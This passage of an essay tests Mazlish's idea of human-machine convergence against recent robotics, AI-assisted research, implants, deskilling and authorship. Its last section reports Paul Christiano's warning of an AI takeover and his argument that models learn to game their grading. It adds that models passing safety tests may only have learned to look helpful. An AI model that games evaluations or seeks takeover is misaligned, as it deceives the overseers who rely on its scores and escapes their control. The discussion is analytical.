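Google DeepMind's robots are nearer to what Mazlish had in mind, because the company trains models specifically to move them. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced the latest as a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into containers, with a success rate of 96%. One model kept track of the job while Gemini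 Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The site adds that the company did not disclose how many trials it ran or how fast the line was moving. One failure in 25 may be too many for a car factory, and a proof of concept can't show how the robot would do over a year of shifts. In other tasks, the same model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time, according to the robotics reporters at 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

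AI's intellect mostly advanced apart from the body until the autumn of 2026, when much of it turned out to carry over to controlling robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems that control robots, and general-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Among 21 language models, those that were better at writing code were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots better than their coding scores predict. Playground suspects that their makers have begun training them for robots, though this can't be confirmed from public results. Language models remain slow and expensive at controlling robots. On the hardest tasks with real robots, the best one fully finishes one in ten, and each success takes about half an hour and costs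 about $115.

Dreyfus held that people can pick out what is essential because they live in the world. A system without a body can evidently do this in operator theory, but Dreyfus may have been right about everyday physical tasks such as using a dishwasher.

### Help with designing successors

The best evidence on machine evolution comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

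If METR is right, machines are now an important cause of better machines. That is more than Mazlish's reviewers credit him with predicting, but it isn't reproduction, in which a parent passes on its own traits. A model that writes code for a training run may do a great deal to improve the new model without making it resemble itself. The new model gets its traits from its data, design and training, all of which the company decides. When one model writes the text that another learns from, the process is closer to inheritance. Engineers can also copy a model exactly, which gives perfect heredity but no variation for selection to work on.

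The humanoid test at Artificial Analysis involved an odder kind of inheritance. After the practice episodes, the testers kept only the notes and code that the model had written, and they started each scored attempt as a fresh run with a copy of those files. Software can easily pass on what it acquires, which is how Lamarck thought animals evolved, though animals mostly don't do this. In this test, the testers passed on the files rather than the model doing it itself.

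Selection among AI systems is fast. In three months, newly released systems took nine of the top ten places in Playground's ranking. But they displaced the old ones because companies built and released them, so the answer to Kling's question about where such machines come from is the same as in 1999.

### Implants, students and doctors

*Homo comboticus* was to be more mechanical in body and in mind. Brain implants are the clearest case of a more mechanical body. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar et al., 2025) describes a man who had lost most of his speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Electrodes implanted in his brain recorded its activity as he tried to talk, and a computer turned the recordings into a synthetic voice almost at once. Listeners could make out a little over half of the words, compared with about 4% when he spoke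 without the implant. The result comes from one patient, and the implant restored only part of an ability that most people have. It is good evidence for the dependence claim but no evidence of a new species, because his children would not inherit the implant.

The evidence about the mind comes from testing people after the machine is taken away. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% worse in the exam, when nobody had a chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared by teachers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without one.

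Experienced professionals may be affected too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examine colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI, before and after the clinics began using it for some patients. They report that the share in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was not a randomised trial, so some other change at the clinics may explain the fall.

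Both studies support the dependence claim, though hardly in a form Mazlish would have welcomed. The lasting effect on people after the machine was gone was, if anything, a loss. Both studies concern habits and skills, as La Barre would have expected, and the Turkish trial suggests that the effect depends on how the software is designed.

Mathematicians are now going through this kind of cultural change. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»*, summarises the journalist Jordana Cepelewicz's suggestion that they should stop competing to solve problems and instead interpret what machines produce. Alpöge, whose proof helped cause the change, wrote of the "loss of a principal guiding light". It would be strange to say he belongs to a different species from the mathematicians of 1993, although his working life is very different from theirs.

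### Who signs the paper

Mazlish thought in 1993 that people were starting to stop separating themselves mentally from machines. We can look for signs of this in the dispute over authorship in mathematics, where mathematicians have to decide whom to name as author. The paper on invariant subspaces is signed "Claude, Anthropic". Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", which makes the model sound like a colleague but leaves him as the discoverer. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and that thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

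This dispute over authorship is less informative about the fourth discontinuity than it looks. Authorship is partly about who gets the rewards and who answers for the mistakes. A mathematician could believe that Claude reasons exactly as she does and still refuse to list it, because it can't be embarrassed by an error or need a job. Someone else could think of it as a very good calculator and list it just to be accurate about where the proof came from. Companies also have a commercial interest in seeing their products named. The dispute does show that the question has become practical, since nobody in 1967 had to decide whether to name a computer as an author.

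Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. About two-thirds thought there was at least some possibility that it had experiences, and people who used it more were more inclined to think so. This fits Mazlish's expectation that living with machines would wear down the separation. But the two-thirds includes people who thought it only slightly possible, and people who see a mind in a chatbot may use it more because they enjoy talking to it more.

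By Freud's standard, a claim is a blow to human vanity once enough people believe it, so the survey is some evidence that the fourth step is under way. By Bruner's standard it is no evidence, since people also saw a mind in ELIZA. The survey also shows little sign of wounded vanity, as many of these people seem quite willing to share consciousness with a machine. The mathematicians who signed the declaration may be a better example of hurt pride, but protecting their careers and discipline would be reason enough to sign.

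### Symbiosis and Christiano's warning

Mazlish hoped that people and combots would live in symbiosis. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reason, according to Forbes Australia's report on the lecture, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), is that training rewards a model for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

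Symbiosis doesn't rule this out. Biologists count parasites as symbionts too, and some parasites evolve by much the same process Christiano describes. Reed warblers throw out eggs that don't look like their own, and over many generations this has produced cuckoos whose eggs do. The warblers were selecting for their own chicks, but they could select only for appearance. If people can judge a model only by how its work looks, they may end up with models that are good at looking helpful.

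This also makes reassuring test results harder to interpret. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind released a test of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones along with its new robot model, and its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. That is useful protection against people who want to misuse a robot, but it does little to address Christiano's worry, because a model that had only learned to do well in tests would also do well in this one.

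Mazlish also can't easily treat the warning as resistance. Christiano spent years working on how to make these systems useful, and his argument doesn't depend on humans being special. If anything, it relies on a likeness between humans and AI systems, since students and employees also learn to satisfy whoever grades them. However, the warning is a forecast, and the three-year figure is one expert's judgement. Nobody has observed a takeover, so its likelihood can't be estimated from past cases.

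The current fear also differs from the older ones in that it doesn't require a robot. Frankenstein's creature had a body, and a combot would too, but a model can act through computers and through the people who follow its advice. Machines still can't maintain themselves. People build the chips, run the power stations and replace the broken parts, and as long as machines need them to, each depends on the other. METR's estimate suggests that machines are already taking over a good part of the research. Judging by the dishwasher, the physical work will take them longer, although Playground calculates that since September the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed older rival have doubled about every five weeks.
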